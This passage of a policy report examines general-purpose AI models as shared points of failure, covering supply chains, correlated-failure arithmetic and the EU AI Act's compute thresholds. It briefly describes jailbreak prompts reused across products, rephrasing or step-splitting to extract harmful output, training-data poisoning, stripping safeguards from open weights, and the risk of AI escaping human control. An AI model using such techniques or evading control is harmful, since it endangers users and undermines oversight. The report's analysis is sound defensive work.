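# Regulating general-purpose AI models as single points of failure: the EU AI Act and the approaches of the UK, the US and China

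## How one AI model comes to underlie many products

A general-purpose AI model is a trained program that can carry out many tasks, such as drafting text, writing code or interpreting images, and that companies can build into many products. Only a few firms make the leading models, and many other firms and public bodies rely on them. A fault in one model, or its sudden withdrawal, can therefore affect banks, hospitals and schools that have little else in common. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the companies that make the models, while the United Kingdom, the United States and China intervene at other points. Financial regulators already have rules for suppliers whose failure would disrupt a whole sector.

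The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers first train a general-purpose model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whenever the model gets an example wrong, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developers then train the model further on narrower material to prepare it for use. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why most companies use a model that someone else made.

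An AI model is one component of a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a product in which OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. A fault in the chat window affects people who use ChatGPT, but a fault in a model's weights is carried into every product that uses the model, including products that do not carry OpenAI's name. The AI Act also treats models separately from products. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act counts a model as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and that it places duties on the "provider", generally the developer that makes the model available in the EU. A company that builds a product on someone else's model is a downstream provider. An organisation,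 such as a hospital, that uses the product in its own work is a deployer.

### Three ways to depend on a model

A company can use the model over the internet by sending requests through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on machines that the provider controls, and the customer never holds the weights. The provider can fix or introduce a fault for all its customers at once, and it can also change its terms or switch the model off.

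If the developer has published the weights, a company can instead download them and run this "open-weight" model on its own machines. Nobody can then turn the model off from outside or recall it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users can more easily remove the safeguards from such models. A flaw discovered after release stays in each copy until that copy's owner fixes it.

The third route is to adapt a model by further training, or fine-tuning. A firm might train a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images, then sell the result under its own name. Most of what the new product has learned still comes from the original. Applications often inherit risks that arise in the design of the underlying model, as Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert pointed out in *Governing General Purpose AI*, a brief for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, written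 while EU legislators were still working on the AI Act. Developers can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. The student learns to imitate the teacher without access to its weights, so two products may behave in similar ways even though the student's developer never downloaded the teacher.

Once a company has built on a model, switching to another provider is expensive. It can involve retraining and re-testing the application, rebuilding engineering workflows and teaching staff a new system, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Many providers also bundle the model with analytics and developer tools that customers come to need. Customers can always switch in principle, but that option may be of little use during an outage.

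### From model maker to patient

Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical but ordinary case. A software company sells hospitals a tool that turns doctors' dictation into text. The tool may be a fine-tuned version of a model from further up the supply chain. The text goes into an electronic record system run by a second company. A third company's product uses the records to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so that staff know whom to treat first.

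The dictation company then releases an update that is better on average but worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. Nobody notices, and the wrong words enter the records. In some hospitals, the sepsis scores stop matching patients' real risk, and doctors respond more slowly to people in danger. Several hospitals drop the sepsis product, although its maker has changed nothing.

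The dictation company may not know that its update affected a sepsis tool, and the sepsis company may not know that the dictation company exists. Buying a different sepsis tool does not help a hospital if the replacement uses the same faulty notes. If the error were instead in a general-purpose model that several dictation companies had adapted, the same terms could go wrong in hospitals that use different dictation tools, record systems and sepsis scores. This case is hypothetical and does not show how often such failures happen, but every link in it is a normal commercial arrangement.

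### What "single point of failure" covers

Engineers call a component a single point of failure if it has no backup and its failure stops the whole system. The usual remedy is redundancy, such as a second pump or power line, but an identical spare can fail in the same way as the original if the cause is a condition nobody anticipated. NASA requires its space systems to survive at least one failure without catastrophe, and warns that redundancy alone does not meet the requirement. A backup of a different design works much better, provided that the two have no hidden link, such as a single conduit carrying power to both.

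The warning applies to AI products with little change. A hospital that uses dictation tools from two companies has a backup if one company goes bankrupt, but if both tools use the same model, it has no backup for an outage or error in that model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on whether British financial firms can keep operating through disruption, adds that no firm can fully observe this shared dependence from its own position. Each firm has good reasons for choosing the model it does, and the sector ends up relying on the same one.

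Policy writers have used the term "single point of failure" more loosely than engineers do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that bugs, vulnerabilities or biases in the dominant models could cause simultaneous failures across sectors, and its 2026 successor states outright that reliance on a few models "creates single points of failure". The term covers at least four different problems, which call for different remedies.

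An outage, a cyberattack, a court order or a commercial decision can make a model unavailable, and every product that calls it then stops working unless it has a backup. This is what engineers mean by a single point of failure. Hopkins and colleagues cite a precedent from ordinary software, the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded millions of travellers in July 2024. Unavailability is at least easy to notice, and firms that run downloaded weights on their own machines largely avoid it.

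The model may make the same mistake in every product built on it, while the products keep running. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a shop whose chatbot refuses to discuss cleaning products or BB guns because the maker of the underlying model has ruled such topics out. This is a nuisance in one shop, but it is more serious when institutions screen loan applicants or patients with the same model and all turn away the same people. Researchers still have to measure how much the errors actually overlap. Downloading the weights does not protect against this kind of failure, because the downloaded copy makes the same mistakes.

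One weakness in a model may expose every product built on it. An attacker who finds a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards in one product can try it on all the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that such attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Unlike a shared mistake, a shared weakness does no harm until someone finds and uses it, which may take months, so a lack of past incidents is little evidence that a model has no such weakness.

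Finally, a dangerous ability may become available to everyone with access to a model. In one competition described in the same report, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In these cases the model does what a user asks, without any malfunction, and the people harmed may never have used it. A hospital's backup supplier does not protect it against an attack that somebody else planned with a model's help. One company's decision to release a model can be enough to bring about such harm, which is probably why this risk is discussed alongside single points of failure, although strictly speaking it is not one.

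Unavailability, shared mistakes and shared weaknesses are all correlated failures, in which several users fail at the same time or in the same cases because they share a cause. A dangerous ability, by contrast, can cause harm even where nobody depends on the model. Fixing one kind of failure can also cause another. If a regulator or provider withdraws a model to end a shared mistake, everyone who relied on it loses access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives operational disruption as one reason faults are hard to fix after deployment. The later sections keep to these four kinds of failure.

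### How many people and firms, and how few models

The available figures count either the users of one product or the firms that use AI of any sort. Neither measures how many people rely on one model across all the products built on it. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item of 3 December 2026 that relays a Bloomberg report of an OpenAI press briefing. In February 2026 the company had reported 900 million weekly users and more than 9 million paying business users. The more detailed statistics in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) cover only individual plans. None of these figures includes a patient whose doctor dictates into another company's tool, even if that tool runs on an OpenAI model.

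The best evidence on firms' use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks and asks each whether it has used AI in "any of its business functions" during the previous two. The share that said yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the round covering 21 September to 4 October, it had reached 24.6% overall and 27.6% in health care and social assistance, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that reproduces the Bureau's data.

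Large firms use AI much more than small ones. The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive rounds of the survey up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Counting firms can therefore understate dependence on AI, because it gives small and large firms equal weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the period from November 2025 to January 2026, but that those firms accounted for 32% of employment.

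Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable with later ones, because the Bureau broadened its question that month. It had previously asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the questionnaire has used "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", which may affect comparability again.

In the EU, 20.0% of businesses used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to the official portal data.europa.eu. The figure covers firms with ten or more employees and ranges from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, which cites the EU's statistics agency.

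Other sources give much higher numbers, mostly because they cover different groups. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that more than half of US businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but this figure comes from the payments company Ramp and describes the businesses in its own transaction data. The investor Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites the figure alongside a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly; over a third of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

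These percentages don't measure how much firms depend on AI. The Census Bureau's examples of AI include machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm with an old, specialised program can answer yes. Firms may also use AI only lightly. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Many such firms could probably work for a day without their model, but they count the same as a hospital that couldn't because it had rebuilt its record-keeping around dictation software.

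The evidence on concentration is thinner. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that market shares for general-purpose AI are highly concentrated among a few companies, and attributed this to the cost of entry and the advantages of size. It also found little research on how to predict or mitigate single points of failure. The 2026 edition reports that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in health care, finance and education that together affect billions of users. Its most precise figures are for supply, with 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 coming from the US and 24.2% from China. These figures don't measure use, since a notable model can have hardly any users.

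Figures for how much work runs on each model are much harder to find. According to the 2026 edition, even developers and regulators have difficulty knowing all the applications a given model supports, because models are spread across sectors. The Census question does not cover whose model a business uses, and a hospital that had bought a dictation tool might not know whose model it runs on.

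## The argument for regulating the model at its source

Supporters of the EU's approach argue that products built on a general-purpose model inherit its defects, and that only the model's provider can properly examine and repair those defects. They add that one repair by the provider saves thousands of other companies from attempting their own. If this is right, a law that binds only hospitals, banks and their software suppliers holds them responsible for faults they cannot fix.

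### Inherited defects

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, a group of more than 100 researchers at Stanford University, made the argument in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), before most of today's products existed. They introduced the term "foundation model", which means roughly the same as "general-purpose model", and warned that a foundation model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". Any fault that fine-tuning does not correct stays in the product.

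The report's most concrete evidence comes from security research. One study found that adding a single piece of text to any input could make language models such as GPT-2 produce a passage chosen in advance. Another showed that an attacker could target models like CLIP, which links pictures to words, by altering as few as two of three million training examples. Someone who planted such a flaw in a foundation model might affect every product built on it.

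These experiments show how little an attacker needs to corrupt a model, but not how often the corruption survives when a company adapts it. Bommasani and colleagues were more cautious on that point in the body of their report than in its opening summary. They did not know how far different adaptations of one model rely on the same internal mechanisms. For example, they thought it unlikely that GPT-3 did arithmetic with the same parameters it used to translate English into French. If the parameters were different, a fault in one skill might not appear in the other. They also acknowledged that a company might remove unwanted behaviour while adapting the model.

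Campaigners mostly took up the bolder version. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a briefing from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technology, warned that "a single failure could affect hundreds of downstream AI applications". Its example was a model in which researchers had found anti-Muslim bias. The bias could appear in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and in other uses where it might come to light only after small firms had started experimenting.

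ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, told a later EU consultation that widely used models can become "singular points of failure that radiate harms". The phrase comes almost word for word from Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a blog post by two of the Stanford researchers, so ALLAI's use of it is not independent evidence. ALLAI added that AI research relies on fewer and fewer datasets as well as fewer models. Bommasani and colleagues had described how a shared dataset can lead to shared errors, since image models trained on one popular dataset often learned to recognise cows by the green grass behind them. Two hospitals that buy models from different providers may therefore still share some errors.

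### Who can find and repair a fault

In April 2023, while legislators were still deciding whether the AI Act should cover model makers, a group of AI researchers and civil society organisations published a brief against exempting them. It had 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) argued that the original developer can inspect a model's training data and find the gaps in its testing, but most companies further down the supply chain cannot. Models can memorise phone numbers, addresses and medical documents, and a company that has never seen the training data has little chance of knowing whose records its product might reveal.

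The brief also argued that if the law covers only finished products, developers can "profit from a distant downstream application while evading any corresponding responsibility". Sarah Myers West, who co-wrote the brief, told Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, that such a law might give the companies involved a kind of plausible deniability. The signatories thought downstream companies should still be responsible for the particular setting in which they use a model.

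A company that sells an AI tool for a use the Act treats as high-risk must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and other matters. Many of these are technical, and ALLAI argues that compliance "can often only be met at GPAI model level". In those cases, the company can meet its legal duty only with its supplier's help. The Future of Life Institute, drawing on an earlier ALLAI paper, warned that small firms might give up on the best models, leaving Europe behind the US and China. Supporters of duties on model makers thus presented them as a help to European business.

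The Act adopts part of this reasoning. Recital 101, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, gives model providers "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain". They must document their models because downstream providers need to understand a model well to build it into their products and meet their own legal duties. The recital does not mention shared defects or the advantages of repairing them at the source. Recital 110 comes closer to the concern about single points of failure, since it lists disruption of critical sectors and the risk that one event sets off "a chain reaction" across a city or a whole field of activity.

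The claim that only the provider can see the fault needs qualifying. The provider may be the only one able to repair a fault at its source, but it will often depend on its customers to find it. Providers have access to the training data and the weights, but Bommasani and colleagues stressed that nobody clearly understood how such models work or when they fail. Gebru and colleagues conceded that researchers had no settled way to test a model for every kind of harm. Some faults also appear only in use. The dictation company in the first section's hypothetical case could not see the sepsis scores that its update was spoiling. The Stanford researchers noted that companies that discover a bias in their own product have no automatic way to tell the model's developer, who might recognise a common cause only after several such reports.

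### One repair for everyone

Bommasani and colleagues compared a foundation model to a computer's operating system. Attackers focus on an operating system because so many programs depend on it, but for the same reason its maker can spend far more on security than the maker of any single program. They called it a "choke point", where one defence can protect everything built on it. They cited research in which a model that resisted deliberately misleading inputs kept that resistance after it was adapted to other tasks. They also compared a flawed model to a faulty part used in many cars or aeroplanes, and concluded that developers of foundation models bear a greater duty of care than other developers.

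The Future of Life Institute turned this into a proposal for legislation. An independent body would assess each general-purpose system before it went on sale. Without that assessment, each of the hundreds of companies that might build on the system would have to test it, with less information than its developer has.

Gebru and colleagues went further and wrote that some harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself". That is too strong as a general rule, because a company that builds on a model can filter its output, have staff check it or restrict what the product does. But these measures may be expensive and fail to stop some harms, and every company has to pay for its own, which is a good enough reason to regulate the model itself.

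A repair at the source does not reach copies of the model that other companies have already downloaded, and a bad repair, like the hypothetical dictation update, spreads as quickly as a good one.

### The arithmetic of dependence

If 100 firms each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, one firm fails per day on average. This is true whether or not the firms share a model, but sharing one changes how likely they are to fail on the same day.

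If 100 firms each fail on 1% of days, independently of one another, ten or more fail on the same day about once in 13 million days, or once in roughly 36,000 years. If they all use one model and fail only when it fails, all 100 fail together three or four times a year, and none fail on the other days.

The variance of the number of failures, which measures how far that number strays from its average, captures the difference:

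Var(X) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here X is the number of firms that fail on a given day, n is the number of firms and p is each firm's chance of failure. Each firm either fails or does not, so the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), or 0.0099. For 100 independent firms, the variances add up to np(1 − p), or 0.99.

The square bracket accounts for firms failing together. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely any two firms' failures coincide, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if the two firms always fail together. Each firm's failure can coincide with those of n − 1 others, here 99, so the formula multiplies ρ by 99. Even a weak correlation therefore has a large effect when there are many firms.

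| Correlation ρ | Chance that a second firm fails, if one has failed | Variance | Typical distance from the average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 1.0 firms |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1.97 | 1.4 firms |
| 0.1 | 11% | 10.8 | 3.3 firms |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 50.0 | 7.1 firms |
| 1 | 100% | 99 | 9.9 firms |

The average is one failure a day in every row, but the variance, and therefore ρ, matters because 100 failures on one day usually do more harm than 100 failures spread over 100 days. A hospital whose record system goes down can send patients to the hospital across town, unless that hospital's system is down too. The same reasoning applies to shared mistakes if one counts loan applicants instead of days. An applicant whom one bank wrongly rejects can try another, but if ρ is 1, every bank makes the same mistake. Philosophers disagree about how serious a wrong that is, which a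 later section discusses.

The correlation also affects how much a repair at the source can achieve. Suppose half of each firm's failures come from the shared model and half from causes of its own. Then ρ is about 0.5, and the model makes all 100 firms fail together about once every 200 days. A provider that eliminated the model's faults would prevent these joint failures and halve each firm's failure rate. If the model causes only one in 100 of a firm's failures, ρ is about 0.01, and the same repair would barely lower each firm's failure rate. It would still prevent a joint failure of all 100 firms about once every 27 years.

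The case for regulating the model therefore depends on ρ, and counting the firms that share a model is not enough to determine it. Nor does a high ρ prove that the model caused the failures, since firms may fail together because they rent the same data centre or because some cases are hard for any system. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warned of "unprecedented systemic failures" if a whole field came to build on one or a few models, and set out to measure how much sharing a model makes outcomes more alike. A later section covers the results.

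The idea of systemic risk has a longer history in finance, where correlation is part of the definition. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) quotes Kaufman and Scott, who define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as shown by "co-movements (correlations) among most or all parts".

Regulators could lower either p or ρ. Safety duties on the provider lower p but leave the firms as dependent on the model as before. Spreading the firms across several models lowers ρ but makes smaller joint failures more frequent. If 20 firms use each of five equally reliable and independent models, all 100 will almost never fail together, but at least 20 will fail on nearly 5% of days. The average remains one firm failure a day.

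### From rules for uses to rules for models

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 did almost nothing to regulate models at their source. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the framework originally centred on AI systems in their context of use and made the providers of those systems primarily accountable. A tool for screening job applicants could be high-risk because of what employers do with it. A general-purpose model had no predetermined use, so the rules largely did not cover its developer. Gebru and colleagues read Article 28 of the proposal as making the developer responsible only after significantly modifying or adapting the system for a high-risk use.

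The Council, which represents the member states' governments, took up the question first. Under Slovenia's presidency it drafted a separate article on general-purpose AI systems, and France, which held the presidency next, considered moving and revising it. The position the Council agreed in 2022 placed requirements on the original providers but left the Commission to work out the details. A provider could also avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues called this a "dangerous loophole", because a sentence in the small print would pass all the liability to companies with less information and less money.

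After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, general-purpose models moved to the centre of the negotiations. *General Purpose AI* (Muller, 2023), a policy brief for ALLAI, reported that by the end of March 2023 proposals ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act to giving it its own legal status. In April, days after the researchers' brief, 12 members of the European Parliament published an open letter calling for rules on powerful general-purpose AI (SiliconANGLE, *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI*, 2023). Parliament's position, adopted in June, placed duties directly on providers of foundation models, regardless of what their customers later did with the models.

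Parliament, Council and Commission then had to agree on one text. By October they were discussing several tiers of obligations, including one for "general purpose systems at scale". Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) urged them to drop that tier. The company argued that the field was too young for anyone to know whether the proposed thresholds measured risk, and that hasty changes could have unintended consequences for providers, deployers and users.

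### The objection of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, tried to return the Act to its original design. Their informal negotiating paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), supported comprehensive regulation of AI systems but opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the inherent risks lie in the application. According to Rinke's Reuters report, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of "un-tested norms".

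There is a serious argument for regulating particular uses instead of the model. The same model can write birthday poems and assess creditworthiness, and a mistake that is harmless in a poem may lead a lender to refuse a family a mortgage. A rule for the model has to cover both uses, while a rule for credit scoring can be as strict as the risks of credit scoring require. Bommasani and colleagues themselves observed that the social effects of a particular system with particular users are easier to reason about than those of a model that others might adapt in unforeseen ways.

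The governments also had commercial reasons. According to DailyAI, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe needed to "regulate the applications and not the technology" to compete with the best. One idea in the negotiations was to bind only the largest providers, most of them American. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that the three governments feared customers would then trust smaller European providers less. Spain held the Council presidency at the time, and when the three governments pressed it to change course, Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting.

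The two sides were closer in substance than the walkout suggests. Under the three governments' code of conduct, developers would publish technical data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. The governments therefore accepted that downstream companies need information only the developer has. The disagreement was about compulsion, and the governments wanted to give companies some leeway over sanctions. Their argument about uses also does little to weaken the case for correcting an error once, in the model itself. The harm an error does depends on where the model is used, but if the error comes from the weights, the provider is still the one who can correct it for everybody.

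The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. Parliament got legally binding duties on model makers, but to limit the burden, the deal reserved the heavier duties for models with systemic risk, a category that Carey notes was added to the Act late in the drafting. Other providers mainly have to supply documentation and comply with copyright rules. The deal also kept the codes that the three governments had wanted, but as a way to show compliance with the law. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that a company can follow a code of practice to show that it meets its legal duties, and that a company that declines must show this in some other way.

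The Act kept its original rules for high-risk uses and gained a parallel set for models. Carey sees a gap between the two. The law addresses systemic risk at the level of the model, but the harm occurs through the systems people build with it, and those systems may escape meaningful oversight unless their use is already on the high-risk list.

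## Which models the EU AI Act covers and which it treats as a systemic risk

The AI Act sets two tiers of rules for models, with heavier duties for providers of models with systemic risk. In practice, a model's tier depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it. The number of firms that rely on the model matters only if the Commission decides to assess it individually.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

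Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many different products. The definition applies whether customers download the model or use it through an API, but it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

A company can't tell from this definition how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer the rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold comes from Recital 98 of the Act, which treats a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside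 a model, as a sign of generality. Training a model of that size typically takes about 10²³ FLOP.

A larger model does not always take more compute to train, as the Commission's examples show. A model with 600 million parameters took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Another model, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold, because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens.

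The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models among its examples came from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative. The Stack reported that by July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above even the higher threshold, and possibly another 126.

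The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is still general-purpose if it can do many different things, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took ten times that much compute. If the dictation tools at all the hospitals in the first section ran on one specialised transcription model, that model would be a single point of failure, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models would not apply to it.

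A developer outside the EU counts as a provider once its model is available there, including as part of another company's product, unless the developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If a company builds such an excluded model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

### What the Act means by systemic risk

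Article 3(65) defines a risk as systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has "a significant impact on the Union market", and can spread "at scale across the value chain".

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission interprets this as a threshold that rises as the best models improve, so a model that once met it may no longer do so.

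The impact on the market can come from the model's reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model with few users can therefore qualify if one of them could do great damage with it, and the Commission does not have to wait for that damage to occur.

A mistake or weakness in a model can spread down the whole value chain, which is the series of companies between the model's developer and the people who use the finished products. A bug in one hospital's own software stays in that hospital, so it is not a systemic risk in this sense.

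The definition fits some of the first section's four problems better than others. It clearly covers dangerous abilities, which tend to appear first in the most capable models. It is less clear whether it covers outages, which have little to do with capability. If a thousand record systems call a model and it goes offline, they all stop, whether the model is mediocre or the best in the world. The mention of reach leaves room for outages, but the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" weigh against including them.

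The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives these examples of risks: incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, hacking, the manipulation of people and dangers to their fundamental rights. It does not mention outages. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing for legislators, describes the law as regulating general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

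### The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Under Article 51, a model can be classified as a systemic risk in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Before the guidelines came out, the European Commission cited an estimate that training on that scale cost tens of millions of euros. Recital 111 describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as technology changes.

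For most large language models, a provider can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it.

Take a model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and a smaller one with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion:

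6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The larger model uses almost four times the threshold amount of training compute, passing the threshold about a quarter of the way through training. The smaller one uses 63% of that amount and would have to train on roughly 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

If 50 companies build products on the larger model and 5,000 on the smaller, the result is still the same, because the formula has no term for users. Such a split is plausible because smaller models are generally cheaper to run, which gives a firm with a routine task good reason to choose one.

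The formula covers only the main training run. According to the Commission, a provider must also count the compute used for later fine-tuning and for generating private training data, including data it then threw away. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins. The provider of the 405-billion-parameter model would therefore have to give notice before that run.

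When the provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The obvious way is to show, with actual or forecast test results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider must prove its case, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as an argument. In the Commission's view, a model that is safe only because of its filters still poses the risk, and the filters are part of how the provider manages that risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it agrees, they end on the day the provider is told of the decision.

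### Designation and the 10,000 business users

The second route is for models that the presumption doesn't cover. The Commission may designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, are the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy and access to tools, number of registered end users, and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

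This presumption has a much weaker effect than the one based on compute. A model that passes 10²⁵ FLOP enters the upper tier at once, unless its provider can show that it does not belong there. Passing 10,000 business users meets only one criterion in a list, and the model's status does not change until the Commission decides to act. Providers do not have to report passing that number either, because under the Commission's guidelines only events concerning compute currently trigger a notification. The Commission therefore has to find out about widely used smaller models in some other way.

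For a big provider such as OpenAI, which has millions of paying business users, 10,000 is a low number. But such companies' leading models are likely to be in the upper tier already because of their compute, so the user count matters mainly for models like the one with 70 billion parameters.

Those users are hard to count. When a hospital buys a dictation tool, it becomes a customer of the tool's maker, and the provider of the underlying model may never learn that the hospital uses it. Thousands of hospitals could therefore depend on a model with only a few dozen registered business users. A model that anyone can download without registering might have no registered users at all. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has studied how to measure a model's reach, and a later section discusses its findings.

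The Act also leaves unclear whether reach alone is enough to designate a model as a systemic risk. Article 51 refers to capabilities "or" impact, and Recital 111 gives "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But the definition in Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to those capabilities, so a provider designated only because it has many customers could argue that its model does not meet the definition. Article 51 and the recital seem to mean that reach can be enough, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

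It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model for its reach. Article 52 requires it to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's announcement of August 2026, when enforcement began, mentions neither a list nor a designation. A provider whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

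### When adapting a model makes a firm its provider

Many companies fine-tune a model before they sell a product based on it, and the Act does not specify when that makes them providers of a new model. The Commission treats them as such only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change must have used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

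For a model of a given size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so a firm would reach the threshold only by training the model on about a third as many tokens as its developer did. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 5 trillion tokens. The radiology company in the first section, which adapts a model with its own collection of images, would almost certainly stay far below the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes it as high enough that most firms that fine-tune models would not reach it.

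A lower threshold applies if the firm does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it. The firm then becomes a provider at a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. Oddly, a firm adapting the 70-billion-parameter model would become a provider at about 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion, purely because the developer had kept its figures secret.

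A firm that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the firm also takes on the heavier duties.

The rule keeps responsibility with the original developer in nearly all cases, which fits the argument for regulating models at their source. It works less well for changes that use little compute but have a large effect. For example, removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes far less than a third of the original training compute. The Commission could still treat a firm that does this as a provider, because the underlying test is whether systemic risk has changed significantly, but a firm that checks only its compute would conclude that it had no duties.

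### Whether compute is still a good measure

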